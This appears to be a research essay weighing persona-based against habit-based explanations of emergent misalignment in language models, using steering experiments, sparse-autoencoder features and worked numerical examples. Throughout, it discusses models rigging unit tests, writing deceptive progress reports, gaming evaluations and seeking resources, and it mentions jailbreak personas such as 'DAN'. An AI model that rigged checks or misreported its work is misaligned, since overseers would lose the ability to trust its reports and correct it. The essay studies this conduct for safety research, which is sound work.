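A defender of the character explanation might reply that it doesn't depend on finding a part of the network that represents the corner-cutter. A bank can be cautious without employing any cautious people, if its lending rules exclude risky loans. Calling the bank cautious is still accurate, and it helps an outsider predict how the bank will treat a new kind of loan. Similarly, "the Assistant has become a corner-cutter" could be true of a model and help predict its behavior, whatever is happening in its weights and activations.

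This seems right as far as it goes, but the character description is useful only if it predicts something. If the bank's rules cover only mortgages and it lends recklessly to restaurants, "cautious" just summarizes the mortgage rules. In the worked example, a single number, the corner-cutter's share of 41%, predicts 17% deception in progress reports and also gives a prediction for every other task on which the two types differ. That takes less work than measuring each task separately. If researchers need a different share for each task, they might as well list how often the model misbehaves on each one.

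Korbak and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same training objective, one as reinforcement learning and one as Bayesian inference, and argue that the Bayesian one is better. They call the reinforcement learning description "just a redescription", correct for a particular choice of reward function. They argue that reward maximization without the penalty makes a model collapse onto a few high-reward outputs, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. The Bayesian description covers those other methods and explains why the penalty is there. Two descriptions can therefore be mathematically equivalent in one case and still differ in how well they extend to others. A purely high-level version of the character explanation could, at most, have this kind of advantage over the habit explanation.

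Treating character as only a summary of behavior drops Marks and colleagues' claim that internal representations of personas are among the causes of the Assistant's behavior. Based on that claim, they expect developers to be able to audit models by monitoring activations for traits such as deception, because a deceptive Assistant should reuse the representations that the network learned from deceptive people in text. If character is only a good summary, there may be nothing for such a monitor to detect. A steering experiment that found no representation of a corner-cutting persona would then count against the causal claim but not against the summary.

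### When heavy training changes the persona itself

The balance between reweighting and reshaping also depends on how hard developers train. In the example, multiplying the odds of cheating by 10,000 instead of 100 raises the whole model's cheating rate to 99%. The corner-cutter's share rises from 41% to 67%, and a stronger reward can't raise it further. By then both types pass the tests nearly every time, so the reward no longer favors one over the other. The conscientious type now cheats 98% of the time, which makes it questionable to still call it conscientious.

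The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* similarly suggests that in real models, weak reinforcement learning may look like a choice among personas, while strong reinforcement learning does not fit that description at all. The post's main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read under enough reward pressure, which wouldn't happen if training were only selecting a more careful or more honest human-like writer. The mixture can formally account for this, since the starting model gives even gibberish some tiny probability that reward can multiply, but it would be odd to attribute the unreadable reasoning to a character from pretraining.

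The example only partly supports the claim about weak training. When the odds of cheating rise very slightly, about two-thirds of the extra cheating comes from reshaping and a third from reweighting. These proportions depend on the invented numbers, and if every type either always cheated or never did, all of the change would come from reweighting. Whether weak training mostly selects among a network's personas therefore depends on how sharply they differ on the task, which someone would have to measure.

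Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, raised the same issue with Marks in a written exchange about the persona selection model. In the scenario, developers first train a model into a stable identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and heavy training on long tasks then distorts that identity. Sometimes the model's concepts shift, so that it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest. (The character-trained models' excuses in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment look a bit like this.) In other cases the model starts out gathering resources to be a better assistant, and training gradually removes the intermediate reasoning because it takes time, until the model pursues resources for their own sake. Gathering resources began as the character's choice, but by then it is much more like a habit.

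Marks asked whether these goals would belong to the Assistant or to the underlying network. Kokotajlo answered that they would be the Assistant's, but that he found the terms increasingly misleading, because this much reinforcement learning makes the model very different from a text predictor and the distinction between Assistant and model breaks down. Marks then asked whether he meant a structure that descends from the Assistant but resembles no persona in the pretraining data, much as mammals' forelimbs descend from a common ancestor's but look very different from one another. Kokotajlo said he meant exactly that.

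Marks and colleagues used forelimbs in their original post to illustrate their argument about reuse. In the exchange, the same comparison also shows a limit of the persona explanation, since a bat's wing is an adapted forelimb too, and a person who knew only the ancestor wouldn't have predicted flight. A structure like the one Marks described would count as a persona by origin, but knowing how human characters behave would be less and less help in predicting what it did. Marks also said in the exchange that either a persona or some other kind of agency could produce behaviors such as seeking power and gaming evaluations, and that he didn't know of good evidence about which was responsible in current models.

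## Can either explanation absorb any result?

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post argued that, for most of the experiments cited as evidence for the persona selection model, the opposite result would have supported the model equally well. The commenter's main example was emergent misalignment. If training on insecure code had taught models only to write insecure code, a defender of the persona selection model could have said that secure code is hard to write, that very little of the insecure code in circulation is malicious, and that most people who write it mean well. The defender could then have argued that such training should produce a well-meaning Assistant who is bad at security, which would have matched that result.

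Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. In each one, the user supplies a program with a gap, and the response fills it with a few lines that contain a vulnerability. He estimated that about a sixth of the responses let anyone on the machine read, change or run a file, though the user never asked for that. Another example, which he picked at random, comes from a telehealth app. The added line unpacks insurance data from users with a Python tool whose documentation warns, in a large red box, never to use it on untrusted data. Marks found it implausible that people who write such code are especially likely to mean well.

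The commenter disagreed. Developers with little training write code like this every day, public repositories contain a lot of old or personal code that nobody meant to be secure, and people often loosen a file's permissions just to get rid of an error message. If there are far more bad engineers than competent attackers, a given piece of insecure code is very unlikely to be malicious. On this reasoning, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time after the training would be evidence for the persona selection model, and emergent misalignment would be evidence against it, because emergent misalignment would imply that nearly everyone who writes insecure code is malicious.

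Marks answered that the rarity of malicious programmers doesn't matter, because the comparison is with the same model before training. All that has to happen is that malicious behavior becomes more common than it was. He added that it is still quite rare in emergently misaligned models. (As written, his reply also has the two of them agreeing that insecure code is more likely to be malicious than not, which the commenter had denied. His argument doesn't need this.)

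### Direction and size

Bayes' rule shows what each of them got right:

P(malicious | insecure) / P(malicious) = P(insecure | malicious) / P(insecure)

The right-hand side is greater than 1 whenever malicious people write such code more often than people in general do, however few malicious people there are. So Marks is right about the direction of the change. If, to use invented numbers, 0.1% of programmers are malicious and write a given vulnerability half the time, while everyone else writes it 5% of the time, then one example raises the malicious share to about 1%. This tenfold increase still leaves 99% of the weight on people who mean well, as the commenter said.

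Training uses many examples, though, and the size of the effect then depends on something neither of them specified. If each example favors malice by ten to one, six examples turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of about 1,000 to 1, and the model should become malicious nearly all the time. But if some well-meaning programmers are so careless that they write vulnerabilities as often as malicious ones do, no amount of insecure code can distinguish the two groups. If these careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a hundred to one, the malicious share levels off at about 1%.

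Marks points out that every response contains a vulnerability. Even a careless programmer sometimes writes secure code, so an unbroken run of vulnerabilities is evidence of malice. If careless programmers write a vulnerability 50% of the time and malicious ones 90%, each example favors malice by 1.8 to 1. Even if careless programmers outnumber malicious ones 100 to 1, ten vulnerabilities in a row would bring the odds to about 3.6 to 1 in favor of malice. The persona selection model could therefore accommodate a final rate of malicious behavior anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%, depending on how often careless programmers write vulnerabilities, which nobody has measured.

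The prediction that malicious behavior will rise after training on insecure code is only about direction. It could still fail, but it isn't very risky, because the accumulation account, on which misbehavior spreads as a by-product of optimization, also predicts a rise.

Marks also conceded that he wouldn't have treated the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the persona selection model, only that it would have been "insane" to treat it as evidence in favor. This position can be consistent. If emergent misalignment had a 30% chance under the model and a 3% chance under its rivals, seeing it would favor the model by ten to one, and not seeing it would count against the model only slightly (70% against 97%). But the position is consistent only if emergent misalignment wasn't highly probable under the model, and in that case it is more accurate to say that the model made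 the result less surprising than that it predicted it.

The commenter suspected that Marks's support for the persona view relied on hindsight. Marks said that he and many others had been skeptical of the view until emergent misalignment changed their minds, so he hadn't started from the conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. The commenter replied that if emergent misalignment hadn't occurred, Marks would have taken its absence as support too. Marks was willing to change his mind, but that doesn't establish what he would have concluded from a different result. Only a statement written before the experiment, specifying which result would support which view, could rule out the commenter's objection.

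### The bird names

Marks's other example is much harder to explain as a habit. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who uses those archaic names is much more likely than a randomly chosen writer to be writing in the 19th century.

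The commenter still tried to explain the opposite result. The internet contains far more text than survives from the 1800s, so a small modern subculture that uses old bird names for fun might outweigh all the real 19th-century writers. A model trained on the names should then keep responding as if it were the present day. The commenter admitted that this argument was far-fetched without a concrete example of such a subculture.

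That subculture, like the careless programmers, would be an innocent group that produces the training data as reliably as the suspicious group does, and so would prevent the wider change. The commenter could tell two plausible stories about insecure code because careless programmers obviously exist in large numbers, but only one about the birds because nobody could identify such a group of bird enthusiasts.

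The bird result supports the general claim that training examples act as evidence about their source, and that the network applies its conclusion to unrelated subjects. It doesn't prove that networks infer *characters*, because the model may have inferred only the date of its text. The result also concerns imitation rather than reward.

### A type who cheats but doesn't lie

The working-days example has a counterpart to the innocent group. In that example, reward raised the corner-cutters' share from 2% to 41%. If that share applied everywhere, deception in progress reports would have risen to 17%.

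Suppose an experiment finds a deception rate of only 9%. A defender of the character explanation could say that the model also contained a third type, the test-gamer, who sees a test suite as a puzzle to beat. Test-gamers rig tests 50% of the time, as corner-cutters do, but deceive people elsewhere only 1% of the time. If they made up 5% of the starting model, taken from the conscientious share, they would take much of the weight that reward moves toward cheats, and the predicted deception rate would fall to 9%. If the experiment had found 3%, the defender could set the test-gamers' share at 30%.

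| Types in the starting model | Rigged tests before training | Deceptive reports after rigged tests, before training | Rigged tests after training | Predicted deceptive reports after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% corner-cutters, no test-gamers | 1.5% | 27% | 60% | 17% |
| 2% corner-cutters, 5% test-gamers | 4% | 11% | 81% | 9% |
| 2% corner-cutters, 30% test-gamers | 16% | 3% | 95% | 3% |
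| No corner-cutters, 2% test-gamers | 1.5% | 1% | 60% | 1% |

(Conscientious engineers make up the rest of each model.)

The second and third rows are easy to check, because adding test-gamers raises the rate at which the model rigs tests before any reward. A researcher who had measured a rate of 1.5% could reject both rows. The last row is harder to check. Test-gamers replace the corner-cutters and both cheating rates match the first row, but the character explanation predicts no spread. Before training, the models in the first and last rows can be told apart only by how often they give deceptive reports after rigging tests.

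With that measurement, researchers can calculate the prediction without listing any types. Let c be the rate of rigged tests before training, d the rate of deceptive reports in conversations with rigged tests, and D the overall rate of deceptive reports. Let m be the factor by which reward multiplies the odds of cheating, which is 100 here. The earlier formulas for reweighting then give

predicted deception = (D + (m − 1) c d) / (1 + (m − 1) c).

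For the first row, the formula gives (0.018 + 99 × 0.015 × 0.27) / (1 + 99 × 0.015), or about 17%. The formula doesn't include the individual types because each type gains weight according to how often it cheats, and summing over the types leaves only the rate at which cheating and deception occur together. When d is higher than D, the prediction can't exceed d, however strong the reward is.

The formula holds only if cheating alone earns reward, the new shares apply everywhere, and training doesn't otherwise change how each type writes reports. Within a type, rigging the tests also mustn't make a deceptive report more likely, so the report should be about some other piece of work. The measurement would also take a lot of sampling. At a cheating rate of 1.5%, ten thousand conversations would contain about 150 rigged functions, and about 40 of those would come with a deceptive report.

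If the formula predicted 17% and training produced 9%, a defender of the persona explanation could no longer add test-gamers to account for the difference. They would have to drop one of the conditions, most naturally the one that the shares apply everywhere. Dropping that one would concede much of what the habit explanation claims.

### How the persona selection model can survive a bad result

Marks and colleagues count behavior that resembles the people and characters in pretraining data as evidence for their view, and behavior extremely unlike any of them as evidence against it. They also say it is often hard to judge which kind a given behavior is, and they discuss several strange behaviors that they think their view can explain.

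Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that the people they supposedly portray would rarely make. One explanation is limited capability. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only this last possibility would be evidence against the persona selection model, which predicts humanlike intentions but not humanlike competence.

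Another possibility is that the network portrays the character badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was correct. People rarely do that. Marks and colleagues guess that the network had learned that the Assistant says no to simple yes-or-no math questions and that it is knowledgeable, but couldn't combine the two convincingly. They explain some jailbreaks similarly. An optimized string of near-gibberish can make a model comply with a harmful request, which they compare to changing a character's behavior by getting its author drunk.

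These explanations are plausible for arithmetic and gibberish. They would be much less convincing for a model that competently rigged tests and then wrote an honest report, but someone could still call that a poor rendering of an honest engineer. A proponent would need an independent sign of failure to prevent this, such as errors becoming rarer as models become more capable, but rigging tests may well become more common.

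"Persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to other text, covers behavior outside the Assistant's turns. Examples include the coin-flip preferences and the fact that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it is given, without chat formatting, the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax. Marks and colleagues present leakage as one of several possible explanations and say that the observations provide little evidence for choosing among them. But if misbehavior counts as evidence of a persona in the Assistant's turn and of a leaking persona in someone else's, then its location can't count against the persona explanation.

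The router, which switches between personas, gives the most freedom to fit results. Marks and colleagues imagine a system trained to keep users engaged that switches to a different personality when it estimates that a user is getting bored. No persona in it wants to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did. A router could also select a corner-cutting persona for date functions and a conscientious one for reports, and so reproduce any pattern of narrow cheating.

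Marks and colleagues offer the router as a way their account might be incomplete, and they never claimed that the Assistant explains everything, so it is a little unfair to call the router an escape route. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more critical and compares their list of possibilities to "an exhaustive free-association", though it allows that an introductory post may not need to be more thorough. The problem arises when someone cites broad misbehavior as evidence for the persona selection model and then explains narrow misbehavior with a router. The weaker claim that personas matter a lot is compatible with both broad and narrow misbehavior, so neither result can be strong evidence for it.

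### How the habit explanation can do the same

The habit explanation has drawn less criticism for fitting any result, probably because nobody has stated it as carefully as the persona explanation. It is at least as flexible, because its central prediction is that a rewarded act will reappear in similar situations, and no one has said how to measure similarity.

Suppose rigged tests rise from 1.5% to 60% and deceptive reports rise from 1.8% to 17%. Deception has risen about a quarter as much as cheating, so a defender of the habit explanation can say that writing a report has a similarity of about 0.25 to the training task, where 1 means identical. If deception doesn't rise, the defender can say the similarity is zero. Either way, the defender has inferred the similarity from the result, so calling the spread "generalization" doesn't explain it. Choosing the share of test-gamers after the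 experiment has the same flaw.

The habit explanation can absorb the effect of framing just as easily. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear. A habit theorist can say that the request became part of the trigger, so the habit stays dormant without it. If the request had made no difference, the theorist could say that the model had attached the habit to the coding task and ignored the extra sentence. Putting the request back in the prompt wouldn't tell the two explanations apart, because an obedient Assistant would also write insecure code when asked.

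A third way to defend the habit explanation against a contrary result is to say that the behavior isn't a habit. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. A defender of the habit explanation can agree and attribute the answer to ordinary text prediction, since the opening sentence invited a stock answer. That seems reasonable here. But if defenders attribute every unrewarded behavior to pretraining and call every rewarded one a habit, the habit explanation only sorts behavior by its training history.

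Researchers could make the habit explanation testable by choosing a measure of task similarity before the reward training. They might compare the activations that different tasks produce in the starting model, or ask programmers to rank the tasks. The habit explanation would then predict less cheating on tasks that are less similar to the trained one. If the measure rated rigging tests for sorting functions as closer to the training task than lying in progress reports, but a model trained to rig date functions lied more often than it rigged those tests, the result would contradict the prediction, even if the lying were described as generalization.

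### Predictions that could fail

The commenter concluded that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations of known results. Philosophers of science call a general form of this view predictivism. *State of the field*, a survey of the subject, describes it as the view that successful predictions usually support a theory better than fitting the theory to known evidence does. Here the reason is that a theorist who already knows the result can choose the types or the similarities that produce it. The bird experiment is still decent evidence, even though the persona selection model's explanation came after the result, because there was so little to choose.

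Some narrower hypotheses about insecure code do make predictions that could prove false. A comment collected in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies* proposes that post-training gives a model an internal estimate of reward, with components such as refusing dangerous requests and avoiding purposeful harm. Training on insecure code would then mainly reverse the harm component. This explains broad misbehavior without a character, and it suggests that insecure code should affect a model much less if the model never had that post-training. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training. That counts against the simplest version of the proposal, although a model trained only to be helpful might still have learned that harming the user is bad.

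*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, offers a persona explanation that depends on the training method. Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The post argues that such a limited method can't easily build features specific to insecure code, so it amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already had. If so, training all the weights should produce less broad misalignment at the same level of skill in writing insecure code. Equal misalignment under both methods would contradict this hypothesis but not the persona selection model itself.

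A misaligned model's descriptions of itself could provide another test. Earlier work found that models tend to describe themselves as more harmful when they behave more harmfully. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, examined how consistent this link is by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of narrowly bad data, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. If the fine-tuning produces a single bad character that knows it is bad, the model's self-descriptions should match its behavior across all six. But a mismatch could also fit the persona explanation, because a deceptive character would claim to be good, unless the explanation's proponents say beforehand which kind of character each dataset should produce.

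## Does broad misalignment run through representations of character that existed before fine-tuning?

If the persona selection model is right about insecure code, researchers should be able to find the network's representation of malicious people, show that it existed before fine-tuning, and change the misbehavior by changing that representation.

Their main tool is steering. Let h be the network's activations at one layer, a list of a few thousand numbers, and let v be a direction of length 1 that goes with some trait, such as malice. Researchers add the trait with

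h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and remove it with

h → h − (v · h)v,

which deletes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If adding v to a normal model makes it misbehave, v is sufficient for the misbehavior. If removing v from a misaligned model restores good behavior, v is necessary. Both tests need a random direction for comparison, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change what a network writes.

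Most researchers measure misbehavior by asking the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores low on alignment but is still coherent.

### Features for villains and for the Assistant

Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into components, called features, that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave about 2.1 million features. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, selected 1,000 features that had become more active on 44 test prompts, and steered with each one. They kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment.

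Wang and colleagues call one of the ten a "toxic persona" feature. According to Costa and Vicente, it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also active in every emergently misaligned model Wang and colleagues examined.

Wang and colleagues chose the features by their effect and interpreted them afterwards. This leaves some doubt about the labels, because someone who knows that a feature causes villainous answers will probably look for villains in the texts that activate it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reversed the order. In four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they read descriptions of the features that bad fine-tuning had shifted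 most, picked about 30 per model that seemed related to misalignment, and then steered the models with them. About one in five of these features produced misaligned answers. On three of the models they also tried 50 random features from the same pool, which almost never produced misaligned answers. Each feature's highest rate of misaligned answers averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and 2% to 5% for the chosen ones.

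The strongest feature was in Gemma 3 27B and responds to attempts to push a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering the model with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad examples.

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and in all four models this also strengthened features for sarcasm and mockery. That is a bit like the bird names. Subtly harmful medical advice has no need to be mocking, but mockery may well go with the kind of person who gives such advice on purpose. (Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment, so this is a pattern within a minority of them.)

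In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), members of the team behind the GPT-4o experiments studied the features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all their misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent. But subtracting features of this kind from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. Adding the villain features did make it misaligned, and suppressing them in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the villain features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

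If fine-tuning reweights existing characters, the model's internal features should show roughly this shift away from the Assistant and toward darker characters. But the assistant feature may represent a tone as much as a character. It also responds to instructional web pages, and subtracting it made GPT-4o's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits without a sparse autoencoder. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions that bring the trait out and under instructions that suppress it, and the "persona vector" is the difference between the average activations:

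v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite).

Developers can use the vector to monitor a model for the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. The method is limited for the present question because evil and kind answers differ in their words as well as in their speaker, so the vector may partly represent the nastiness of the text, whoever wrote it.

Reward can also produce broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. In their written reasoning, the trained models sometimes mentioned other identities, including a "bad boy persona" and "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. Because a reward is a single number, with much less information than a complete bad answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be drawing on a representation the model already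 has. However, their steering experiments used GPT-4o models trained on written examples, so the results don't establish what drives the misbehavior that came from reward.

### One text, two descriptions of its author

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generate a response under a neutral instruction, then ran that response back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description.

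Nadaf collected these differences for four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sports), using 12 pairs of descriptions, and reduced each subject's differences to a subspace, the set of four directions that captured most of them. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score about 0.0008. The model evidently represents a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in similar ways.

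This does not appear to be only a difference in writing style, because about 82% of the persona subspace common to the four subjects lies outside the corresponding style subspace. Subspaces for formal and casual style do, however, overlap more from one subject to another than the persona subspaces do, at 0.80.

Nadaf extracted the subspace from the original model and fixed it in advance, then used it in three experiments. In the first, Nadaf removed it from the activations at every step of a fine-tune that normally produces a model that gives misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The rate fell to zero across all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

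The next experiment added the subspace to the original model, which had received no bad training. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Random vectors of the same size produced no misalignment. Finally, Nadaf fine-tuned a model normally and removed the subspace only when the finished model was writing answers. This eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Something else may cause the rest once the disposition has formed, or removing the subspace at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

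The most serious problem is that removing the representation during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model gave bad advice on the trained subject 90% of the time without the intervention and 0% with it. A habit of giving bad advice on one subject should survive the loss of a general representation of reckless people, so this result could support the character explanation. But Nadaf measured the narrow and broad behavior with the same kind of alignment score, so anything that raises alignment generally will make both disappear.

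The intervention may also have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf didn't test whether the protected model could still play a reckless doctor on request. If it couldn't, we could conclude from the zero only that a model unable to portray a bad character doesn't become one.

The extraction is also ambiguous, though Nadaf doesn't put it in these terms. A prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless is also, in effect, an instruction to be reckless. The subspace might therefore represent what the speaker is like or what the model has been asked to do, and the prompts can't separate the two because the same text conveys both.

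These results all come from one model, and its misalignment was fairly weak. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time. The same code presented as teaching material should have been harmless, but fine-tuning on it produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So some of the evidence for inference over accumulation relies on a more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigns to a set of prewritten good and bad answers.

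On that measure, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further toward bad answers than the first step on the teaching version. The difference was about 7% of the push common to both versions, and ordinary chat data pushed the model at least as far as insecure code did.

The prediction about spreading bad data over more subjects has even weaker support. Bad data on four subjects together raised the probability of the bad answers by more than Nadaf's estimate of their separate effects, but this difference reverses sign when the measure is the gap between bad and good answers.

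### Where the representation came from

Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, and the subspace overlaps considerably with a direction that other researchers have associated with the Assistant, so post-training may have built or sharpened the subspace. Removing only the part that doesn't overlap still prevented all misalignment, but this doesn't show where the subspace came from. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable remaining measurement.

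Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, did look at a base model, though they used a different kind of direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a classifier along this direction ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

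This isn't surprising, because distinguishing malicious writing from decent writing helps a network predict text. But adding the direction to the base model mostly made its output incoherent, so the model could represent the difference but not reliably act on it. Drake and Eberstadt got around this by transferring a direction between two models that shared only their pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, which is a real but small effect.

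To investigate where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through their four models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had produced misalignment. Near the top they found fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, character descriptions from fan sites, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. The corpus is a stand-in for the models' training data, which isn't public, and a document that activates a feature now may not have helped create it.

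They then tried to induce misalignment by fine-tuning models on the documents, which mostly failed. Training on cleaned-up versions, paired with user requests written to match, never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and nearly a third of the answers were incoherent when it reached that rate. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents produced about 4% when used to train the same model.

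Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this more efficiently than web text. The persona selection model may provide another reason for this difference. An assistant that supplies a villain's monologue in response to a matching request is just doing what the user asked, which is weak evidence about its character. Models may also learn poorly from answers that don't look like answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

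### Training can take another route

How developers fine-tune a model also affects whether a persona direction is involved. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%. With LoRA, the rate was 10.4% for the smallest possible set of added weights and 1.3% for a set 64 times larger.

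The activations showed a similar pattern. LoRA on insecure code moved them toward the misaligned direction, while LoRA on secure code hardly did. Full training moved them slightly away, by about the same amount for insecure and secure code, so that shift is a side effect of the method.

This fits the FAR.AI post's prediction that LoRA would rely on an existing persona. Full training seems instead to have taught the model something specific to code, which is roughly what a learned habit would look like. But the fully trained model wrote insecure code only about 10% of the time on Drake and Eberstadt's measure, so it hadn't learned the habit very well. And full training on bad medical advice produced 22% misalignment, so extra capacity doesn't always keep what a model learns from bad data narrow.

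Drake and Eberstadt propose that, in the network's representations, insecure code lies far from broadly malicious text and bad medical advice lies close to it, so a model with enough capacity can learn the insecure code separately. How openly harmful the data was didn't predict the outcome. Their extreme-sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of four datasets but produced only 6.4%.

The main removal test used the model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own misaligned direction after training cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing a direction taken from models trained on insecure code didn't lower the rate.

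Their strangest result came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the misaligned direction from its activations during training on bad medical advice roughly doubled misalignment, from 24% to 50%, and did so in all three training runs. Drake and Eberstadt think the network compensated for the subtraction by learning to shift its activations further toward malice to fit the bad advice, and that this extra shift remained when the subtraction stopped. When a direction is removed completely, as in Nadaf's work, a larger shift along it does not help the network fit its training data.

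| Intervention on the persona direction or subspace | Without it | With it | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal throughout training (Nadaf, 14B) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Addition to the original model, highest usable strength (Nadaf, 14B) | 0.0% | 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Removal after training (Drake and Eberstadt, 32B) | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Subtraction during training (Drake and Eberstadt, 7B) | 24% | 50% | 16–19% |

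(The figures are rates of misaligned answers. Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt used different questions and judges, so only comparisons within a row are safe.)

Training can also get around a penalty on bad directions. Nadaf cites two earlier attempts that penalized such directions instead of removing them. In Chen and colleagues' attempt, the model came to represent the trait along different directions, and in the other, misalignment returned on a second pass through the data. A character could survive a change of direction, since it need not be tied to a particular one. But such a change makes "the direction for malice" less stable than the phrase suggests.

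### Explanations without a character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona is a mistake. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training data. Then they fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Answers were less evil for prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

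An evil system prompt produced no such pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

This rules out a complete switch to an evil character, though few people believe that happens. The persona selection model allows the weights on personas to vary with the input. An instruction to be evil determines the persona in every conversation, whereas some bad medical advice may leave the persona uncertain and shift the weights mostly on similar questions. The model could therefore predict a gradual decline, but it didn't do so in advance, and the habit explanation predicts one more directly.

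Li and colleagues' distance is also the kind of similarity measure the habit explanation has lacked, because anyone can calculate it before training. Two details weaken the result somewhat. They report the layer of each network with the best correlation, although the pattern holds across many layers. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from how much room a prompt leaves for an evil answer.

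Li and colleagues' findings on directions are harder for a simple persona account to explain. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice end up with nearly the same misaligned direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice, whose directions had a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But the cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model *more* misaligned.

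This, together with Drake and Eberstadt's failure to transfer a direction from code to medicine, suggests that no single villainous persona is behind all emergent misalignment. There could be several, and a proponent of the persona explanation would have to specify which data selects which persona. The format of the data may also matter more than the persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

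Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a different mechanism, which Vetter and colleagues summarize. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be independent. Suppose training strengthens a feature f by an amount δ, and g is the direction of a neighboring feature. The reading along g then rises by

δ (f · g),

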